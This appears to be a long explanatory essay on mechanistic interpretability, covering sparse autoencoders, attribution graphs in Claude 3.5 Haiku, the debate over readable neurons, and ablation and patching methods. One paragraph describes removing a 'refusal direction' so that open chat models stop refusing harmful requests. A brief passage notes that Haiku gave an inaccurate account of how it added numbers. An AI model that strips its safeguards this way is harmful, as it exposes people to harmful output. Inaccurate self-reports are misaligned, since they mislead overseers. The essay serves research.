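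Two features interfere with each other when they are present together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the reading is ½, ½, 0. The scheme therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together, as is true of most topics. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare enough. Only a few directions in a plane can be nearly perpendicular to one another, but that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the residual stream of a large model has thousands.

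Superposition and polysemanticity are easily confused. Superposition is the claim that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Polysemanticity means that a single neuron responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Superposition might cause polysemanticity, but so might something else, and that second possibility became important in 2026.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

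If features overlap in this way, studying neurons one at a time is the wrong method, and researchers need some way to pull the features apart. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Methodological disaster zone* describes its job as disentangling overlapping directions so that each gets a dimension of its own. It takes a vector of activations *x*, turns it into a much longer list *h* in which nearly every number is zero, and tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

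*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of numbers, and *b* and *c* are fixed offsets, all of which the training adjusts. Each column of *D* is a direction, and the whole set of columns is the "dictionary". The list *h* specifies how much of each direction to use. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*h*₁| + |*h*₂| + … + |*h*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, which pushes most entries in the list to zero. Researchers keep the columns of *D* at a fixed length because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking *h* and lengthening the columns.

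They also have to choose λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts, and the choice affects what they find. Suppose the autoencoder can describe a certain *x* with one feature at strength 3, leaving an error of 0.4, or with two features at strength 2 each, leaving an error of 0.1. When λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so using two features gives the lower loss. When λ is 0.5, the losses are 1.9 and 2.1, so using one feature does. The loss doesn't measure whether the original network uses one feature or two. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different dictionaries.

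Many of the resulting features are nonetheless easy to recognise. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million of them from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

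The reconstructions lose a lot, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's version of them. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but noted that losses are hard to convert accurately into computing power. Whatever the exact figure, the dictionary misses parts of the activations that the model needs.

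### From a list of features to a circuit

To explain how a model answers a question about Texas, researchers need to identify a circuit, because knowing that the model has a feature for Texas isn't enough. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the network as a graph of nodes joined by weighted connections and formally defines a circuit as a smaller graph inside it that carries out a particular computation.

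In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for drawing such graphs, and Jack Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder reads the residual stream going into a feed-forward network and predicts what that network will add to the stream, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given. Their transcoder had about 30 million features, each of which could contribute to the predictions for its own layer and every later one. The researchers could then replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder and study features instead of neurons.

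For a single prompt, they fixed the attention weights at the values they had in the real model. With those fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = activation of *s* × connection strength from *s* to *t*

The effects on *t* and a constant add up to the input that determines how active *t* is. An attribution graph shows these effects, from the words of the prompt through the active features to the scores for the next token. The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the nodes that matter least to the answer. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, name it, and group features that seem to do the same thing.

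The transcoder also makes mistakes. Wherever its output differs from the real network's, the researchers add an error node equal to the difference. An error node can affect later features, but nothing in the graph explains its value. With these corrections, the graph always ends in the model's real answer, however poor the features are, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. That evidence has to come from interventions on the original model.

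### Dallas, Texas, Austin

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. Or it could have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts.

Lindsey and colleagues found both. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activated features for saying "Austin". There was also a weaker connection directly from Dallas to Austin.

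To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the model and checked the effects further along. Suppressing the "say a capital" features, for instance, made the model output "Texas". They then replaced the Texas features with features taken from other prompts. California features produced "Sacramento", and Georgia features produced "Atlanta". The method also worked for the Byzantine Empire, producing "Constantinople", although the researchers had to apply the new features more strongly for places that weren't American states.

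These swaps are hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", but the answer matched whatever place the researchers had substituted at the intermediate step. The result covers this kind of question in one model, and it doesn't show how often Haiku reasons in steps when it could use a shortcut.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

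Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph contains two main paths that run at the same time.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Some features respond to numbers near 36 and others to numbers near 60, and together they activate features for a sum of roughly 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" jointly activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

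Neither path would be enough alone. The size estimate only has to land within 5 of the true sum, since numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If the estimate were 89, the model would answer 85. A child who forgot to carry the 1 would also answer 85, so nobody could tell from that answer which method had produced it. But an estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which nobody gets by forgetting to carry. When the researchers asked Haiku to explain its method, it answered that it had carried the 1.

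The table-like feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one list of academic citations, the model had to predict a year of publication. The journal's volume number ended in 6 and the year before its founding ended in 9, so their sum, the publication year, ended in 5. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the feature helped to produce that digit.

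In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already studied arithmetic with a different method, examining individual neurons in several open models, including Llama 3. About 1.5% of the neurons in each layer accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance. Each of these neurons tended to follow a rough rule, such as firing when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, or when a number leaves a certain remainder. Every neuron that fires raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score. When the researchers silenced neurons whose rules applied to a given problem, accuracy on that problem fell more than when they silenced the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb, rather than a single algorithm.

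Both groups found rules about the rough size of numbers and rules about their digits or remainders, though this account sounds less flattering than the one from Haiku. The accounts differ mostly in how the rules combine. Rough rules can give an exact answer if they happen to exclude every wrong one. For a two-digit sum like 36 + 59, "near 92" and "ends in 5" leave only 95. For longer numbers, the model would need more rules or another method, and Haiku's graph for that sum doesn't show which it would use.

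### How much do the graphs cover?

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter. They said that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing, and that a person needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

The transcoder's errors account for some of the gap. In a companion paper, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller, 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward networks and no error nodes to correct it. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. On long or unusual prompts, error nodes can make up much of the graph, leaving little to interpret.

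Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph for Dallas shows that information moved from one word to another but also leaves out why attention moved it there. When the interesting part of a task is finding the right word to look at, the graph omits that part.

### Were neurons readable all along?

The graphs depend on the belief that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be useful for analysis. Cammarata disputed that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the Goodfire essay from October 2026. Cammarata helped discover some of the classic polysemantic neurons, which appear to respond to unrelated things, but now says that researchers, Cammarata included, misread them. For example, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

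Some of the evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With the same size and training data, but newer design features that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things as superposition predicts they would. For example, a single neuron stood for cars in general, where a larger network had several neurons for different kinds of car.

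Cammarata proposes that a language model neuron's odd mix of functions often develops from a single function during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might call these inputs unrelated.

Cammarata estimates in the essay that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the stream in opposite directions, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. The estimate comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 7% of poles had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

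Cammarata warns against taking the number too seriously. It depends on what counts as one job and on whether the auditor includes weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as having one job or three. An auditor can make almost any list of texts look like a single topic by choosing a broad enough label. A better test is whether the label lets someone predict when the neuron will fire.

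### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues ran tests of this kind in November on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each feed-forward layer in this mixture-of-experts model consists of many small networks, or "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. On each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests researchers can ignore most weak activations when they describe what a neuron does on ordinary text.

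They then traced which earlier neurons had driven each strong activation of a neuron and which later neurons had used the output. They grouped each neuron's activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by their connections is a better way to count a neuron's functions than comparing the texts that activate it, because the neuron may have the same function in texts on different subjects.

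But finding few modes per neuron isn't enough to show that neurons are special. A random direction, which mixes many neurons, might also sort into a few tidy groups, especially if the sorting method tends to produce them. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since they can find seemingly meaningful features even in networks with random, untrained weights. A random-direction baseline applies the same sorting procedure to random mixtures of neurons, so any grouping created by the method appears there too. Tigges and colleagues included a set of these baselines and concluded from this part of the study that neurons are "atomic units of computation".

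Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions. A second model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers silenced the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

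The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results, since random text is an easy comparison. A vague description such as "something about American states" would distinguish the Colorado neuron's passages from random ones, but not from passages about Utah. The repair test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use, but it covers only the strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

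### What other researchers made of it

Several groups had been working in the same direction. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with autoencoder features. They traced circuits of neurons, including one for questions like the Dallas question, in which small groups of neurons handled the step from a city to its state.

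In the Anthropic work that described the "John" neuron, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. They interpreted these additions with the Jacobian lens, which researchers also use to find the patterns known as the J-space. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which confirmed that facts are spread across neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so they could still be interpreted.

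The most detailed objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of how many neurons a model needs, using 23 open models and allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

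| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out a "shared expert" that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens before they arrived, though nobody has yet checked whether this happens in the model that Goodfire tested.

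This is consistent with the claim that a typical neuron has one main function. The test measures how well a model predicts text of every kind, and a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as it did in the circuits that Arora and colleagues traced.

Another objection is about the texts used for testing. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted to understand models partly to foresee strange and harmful behaviour. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Until someone tests such inputs, it is unclear how far the Goodfire results extend to the cases that matter most for safety.

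*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. The residual stream needs more compression because it has fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, and every layer has to use it. Superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the neurons can have fairly little superposition while the stream that connects them has a lot, and researchers may still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read the stream.

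The sharpest critics doubted that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. The November paper has since supplied some of the measurements the essay lacked, so Potts's criticism holds up less well than Nanda's. Cammarata has also said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

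Nanda and colleagues explained what the parts of a tiny network did and how they combined to add numbers on a 113-hour clock. They also wrote the procedure as a formula that can be checked by hand. For 36 + 59 in Haiku, researchers have identified the main paths and made some successful interventions, but they use error nodes to represent the computation they haven't explained. They have also labelled many of the neurons and features that are active when a chatbot writes a page of argument, but nobody has traced how the chatbot selects the argument.

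## What are causal heuristics, and how far do they get?

Causal heuristics link a cause to an effect without explaining the connection. Experimenters find them by removing or changing part of a system and seeing what fails. In everyday life, people more often predict what a person, an animal or a machine will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

### What damage to the brain can show

In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Leborgne, a patient who understood speech but could say almost nothing except "tan". After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that people need this area to speak. He reasoned that if losing a part also removes an ability, that part was responsible for the ability.

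A brain injury may also impair performance on difficult tasks more than on easy ones, whichever region it damages. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs behaviour X but not Y, and damage to another region impairs Y but not X (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*).

In a famous example from memory research, Henry Molaison could hardly form new lasting memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, but he could still repeat a short list of digits. In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. Together, the two cases suggested that short-term and long-term memory depend on partly separate processes. Molaison's case alone might have meant that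 lasting memories are simply harder to form, but K.F.'s case made that explanation unlikely.

This conclusion doesn't require knowing exactly where the damage was. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on these grounds, arguing that they have contributed mainly by separating the mind's functional components rather than by finding specialised brain areas. Claims about location have sometimes been less reliable. When Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned Leborgne's preserved brain in 2007, they found damage much deeper than Broca could see from the surface.

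A double dissociation can also be misleading about components. In 1993, David Plaut and Shallice damaged an artificial network they had trained to read words. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage to another set had the opposite effect, although the network had no separate part for either kind of word.

Still, the method is useful in brain surgery. Before removing a tumour, surgeons can briefly disrupt a small area of an awake patient's brain with an electric current while the patient names pictures. If the naming stops, they avoid cutting there, without needing to know what the area computes.

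### How researchers ablate, patch and steer a model

Language models allow cleaner experiments because researchers can disable one part, undo the change, and then disable another on the same prompt. The simplest method, ablation, replaces a part's output with zero or with its average over many texts.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Researchers run the model on the France prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Italy prompt, but replace one activation with the saved one from the France run. To see how far this moves the answer towards "Paris", they take the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" in each run and calculate

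effect = (patched − Italy) / (France − Italy)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the France answer. If the score difference is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Italy prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Researchers repeat this for each part and position to see where information about the country affects the answer.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used a refined version of patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually continues with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others keep later heads, called name movers, from attending to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" into the answer. The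 study thus describes what each group of heads does and how the groups work together, as well as identifying which heads matter.

In steering, researchers add something to the model's activations instead of taking it away. They often find a direction *v* by averaging the activations on two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If *v* has length 1, they can strengthen or remove whatever lies along it:

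steering: *x* (new) = *x* + *cv*

removal: *x* (new) = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

The number *c* sets the strength, and *x* · *v* measures how far *x* already points along *v*. If *x* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), removing the part of *x* that lies along *v* leaves (0, 4).

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding a direction in 13 open chat models. For each model, they computed the direction from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This gave the team a great deal of control over refusal, but it did not explain how a model decides that a request is harmful.

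These experiments also test whether a model uses the information it represents, which recordings alone can't show. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that causal relevance is different from a causal role. For example, cutting the power cable stops a cash register from adding, even though the cable does no arithmetic.

### Predicting a system from its beliefs and goals

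If a colleague has agreed to meet outside the library at noon, we can predict without an ablation experiment that they will probably be there. We only need to assume that they remember the plan and want to keep it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Someone taking it works out what a system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act reasonably on those beliefs and desires.

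Dennett contrasted this with two other ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person works from the laws of physics and the state of every part. From the design stance, they assume the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. In one of his examples, a person playing chess against a computer can't follow its voltages and may never have seen its program, but can often predict its reply by looking for its best move.

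This approach also helps predict what chatbots will do. A user who mentions being a beginner can reasonably expect a simpler explanation, as if the chatbot wanted to help and believed that the user knew little. This prediction requires no knowledge of residual streams or attention heads. The approach works partly because the models learn from text by people, who have beliefs and goals, and partly because developers train the models to be helpful.

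The prediction can still fail if the observer picks the wrong goal. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one version of their Othello model on computer-generated games of random legal moves. Most people who saw it continue a game would assume it was trying to win and expect it to prefer a corner, which is a strong position in Othello. But its training gave it no reason to favour good moves over bad ones. Someone who knew this could predict its moves much better by replacing "it wants to win" with "it wants to make a legal move".

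That flexibility is useful for prediction but makes the intentional stance a poor guide to mechanism. A thermostat also behaves as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer. Dennett accepted such cases and held that what matters is whether the strategy predicts reliably. On that view, a successful prediction can justify talk of beliefs, but researchers have to examine the system's parts to learn how it stores those beliefs or turns them into action.

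### When another part takes over

Suppose part A of a network adds 3 to the right answer's score. Part B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.5 if A is missing. Ablation then gives these results:

| Parts removed | Score left | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

In the intact network, A alone produces the right answer's score. But a researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that A hardly matters and B doesn't matter at all. If the only rival answer has a score of 0, removing A lowers the probability of the right answer from about 95% to 92%, while removing both parts lowers it to 50%.

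Wang and colleagues saw something very similar when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small. The difference between the scores for the two names fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, started copying the right name. The researchers called these backup name movers.

One possible explanation is dropout, a training method that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of a network. But Tom McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that another language model, trained without dropout, still compensated for missing layers. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair in several model families in 2024. When they removed a single attention head, later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

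Some of the repair comes from arithmetic rather than from a backup. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its size. If one part contributes 3 in one direction and another contributes 4 at a right angle to it, the total length is 5, so the second contribution becomes 4/5, or 0.8, after rescaling. If a researcher removes the first part, the length falls to 4 and the second contribution becomes 1. The second part now has a larger effect on the answer, although its output hasn't changed. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could repair up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

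Experiments on songbirds show the opposite error, in which a region looks more important than it is. When Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a small region called Nif in zebra finches, the birds' courtship songs broke down at once. But birds with permanent damage to Nif recovered their songs within days, so the region is not essential for singing. Silencing Nif had upset the activity of a downstream region, HVC, which needed time to adjust. Hu and colleagues write that the sudden intervention disrupts downstream circuits instead of isolating what the region itself does.

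An ablation can do the same thing to a language model. Suppose one part always outputs about 10, and a later part always subtracts 10. If researchers replace the first part's output with zero, the subtraction gives −10 instead of about zero. The model never encounters that value in normal use, so its answer may be badly wrong. Replacing the output with its average changes almost nothing. Patching has similar pitfalls. In 2024, Fred Zhang and Nanda found that the parts it identifies can depend on how researchers alter the second prompt and how they measure the answer.

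### Removing several parts at once

When one part can back up another, the obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag tried this on a small artificial network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They had an evolutionary algorithm build the network so that they wouldn't impose a structure of their own. It averaged 337 points, far below a human's 1,652 but enough above the 148 from random moves to show that it had learned something.

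Silencing one neuron at a time suggested that two input neurons mattered most and that a neuron labelled 0 mattered very little. But when connections were cut one at a time, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself. Removing this one connection did more harm than removing the whole neuron with all 11 of its connections, including that one. This is probably because a neuron without its loop keeps sending signals, but the wrong ones, whereas a missing neuron sends none.

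To take account of combinations, they used the Shapley value, which economists devised for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the score when it arrives. For parts A and B above, the calculation is short. A adds 3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after B, while B adds 2.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after A. So

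value of A = (3 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75

value of B = (2.5 + 0) / 2 = 1.25

The two values add up to 3, the score of the intact network. In the Space Invaders network, neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential, and its calculated influence came from the loop.

A large system has far too many combinations to test, with more than a billion for just thirty parts, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders. B's value of 1.25 is also easy to misread, because it mixes what B does in the intact network, which is nothing, with what it does when A is gone. The value gives B fair credit for being able to help, but someone who saw only 1.75 and 1.25 would not guess that B was a backup.

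A second lesion can also repair some of the harm from the first. In 1966, James Sprague reported that cats that had lost vision on one side after damage to the cortex partly regained it after he damaged a second area, in the midbrain. Fakhar and Hilgetag found several pairs of lesions with this effect in their network.

Testing a well-chosen pair of parts can reveal more than ranking every part. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have kept the plan independently, or the two might have depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the wait was over. Evidently,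 each side could keep the plan going and restore it in the other. The experiment worked because the researchers had rival explanations that predicted different results.

### A neuroscientist's tools on a microprocessor

There is usually no way to look up whether a tidy answer from a brain experiment is right. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) got around this by applying the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

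Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as the one that adds two numbers. That circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 switching transistors and all their connections. From this map, they built a simulation that could run real games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor without error, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

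They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours, and first analysed the wiring. An algorithm that sorts parts by their connections found several "types" of transistor. Some of these groups made sense, such as one made up of transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't show how the groups work together to run a program.

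For the lesions, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting. Another 200 each stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that a particular game may or may not need while it starts up, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

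Jonas and Kording also compared the brightness of the latest dot on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. Neuroscientists call this kind of relationship in the brain a tuning curve. Several transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting it. Activity and brightness probably both changed as the game moved between stages.

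Next they looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs showed little correlation, but the group was far more coordinated than independent transistors would be. Recordings from real neurons often show the same pattern. Average activity over larger areas of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation and had no function of their own.

Granger causality did a little better. It tests whether one area's past activity helps predict another area's future activity, beyond what the second area's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

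Finally, they used a method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few underlying patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, so the method did find real features of the chip. But anyone without the list of known signals would have struggled to recognise them, and someone who knows that a processor has a clock is still far from knowing how it adds numbers.

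### Did the chip study treat neuroscience unfairly?

The most common objection, which Jonas and Kording accept, is that a brain isn't a microprocessor. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, and have far more inputs than transistors do. But most of these differences make the chip easier to study, so they don't explain why the methods did badly on it.

Other critics thought the experiments were crude. In a public question session on Reddit, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a reader pointed out that neuroscientists can test specific behaviours, such as whether a monkey with a lesion can still grasp an object but not reach for it, whereas starting a video game involves a huge number of operations at once. Jonas replied that the chip's limited behaviour made it more like a worm than a monkey, and that a larger problem in complex animals is how well their brains recover from damage. The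 reader still had a good point, because Jonas and Kording themselves wrote that lesions would mean much more if they could control which instructions the chip was carrying out.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests directly stimulating small groups of parts, an experiment they left out. Someone could apply every combination of inputs to a few transistors, see that the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and conclude that the group is an AND gate. The next step would be adders and larger circuits. This would probably work on the chip if the experimenter chose groups that form gates. But Benster notes that nobody knows what the corresponding modules in the brain are, or whether the brain has such a neat hierarchy.

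Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing the methods on trained networks instead of a chip. Trained networks are more like brains, and as with brains, researchers don't know what procedure the networks follow. Lindsay sees this ignorance as an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a conclusion that came from their own knowledge. Lindsay recommends that they instead use the method to form a hypothesis, then test it with a new experiment.

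This is good advice for anyone who wants to show that a method works, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against the methods that failed on the chip. Jonas and Kording found very little with those methods even though they knew exactly what they were looking for, and any bias from knowing the answer should have made the methods look better.

In slides for a later talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, they considered what would make each method useful. They suggested that lesions might work if researchers could also control the instructions, and tuning curves if researchers ran many programs and compared activity with instructions. The slide lists "No idea!" for correlations, rhythms and Granger causality.

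*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of what the structures compute. Jonas and Kording themselves make a similar point, that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that manipulating the brain's parts is not sufficient either, since different circuits can produce the same behaviour and one circuit can produce several. Researchers would at least know what the circuit has to achieve if they had a careful description of the behaviour.

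### Networks built from known programs

A chip differs from a language model in many ways, so interpretability researchers have built their own test cases. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a program that translates short, readable instructions into the weights of a transformer. Because the weights come from these instructions instead of training, the network's builders know what every part does.

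One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". A feed-forward layer writes 1 wherever there is an "x" and 0 everywhere else. An attention head then averages these numbers, giving equal weight to each position up to the current one. For "a x b x", the numbers are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer at the last position is 0.5.

Removing the attention head destroys the answer, so the network needs it. But the head might compute the fraction by averaging, or it might copy a fraction that an earlier layer computed. To tell which, a researcher has to check what information reaches the head and how its output changes. If the text becomes "a x b b", an averaging head receives 0, 1, 0 and 0 and should output 0.25, while a copying head would receive 0.25 from the earlier layer.

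Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, since Tracr normally gives each quantity its own place. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic with InterpBench, a set of small transformers that they trained to follow a known circuit. These models' weights look more like those of ordinary models. But the training also kept parts outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so those parts can't act as hidden backups. A method that finds the right circuit in InterpBench may therefore still fail to find the right one in GPT-2.

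### Finding features in random networks

Another way to test a tool is to apply it where there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into features. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the random models and the originals.

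To score the features, they took 100 from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each. The model then saw passages with certain words marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. A good explanation should make this easy.

For the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. In a control that gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. So the test detected something in the random models that they hadn't learned.

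In the random models, a feature tended to respond to one token or a few. Such a feature is easy to explain ("the word *bank*") and needs no learning, because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on particular tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The usual score did not separate the trained models from the random ones, but a measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens did.

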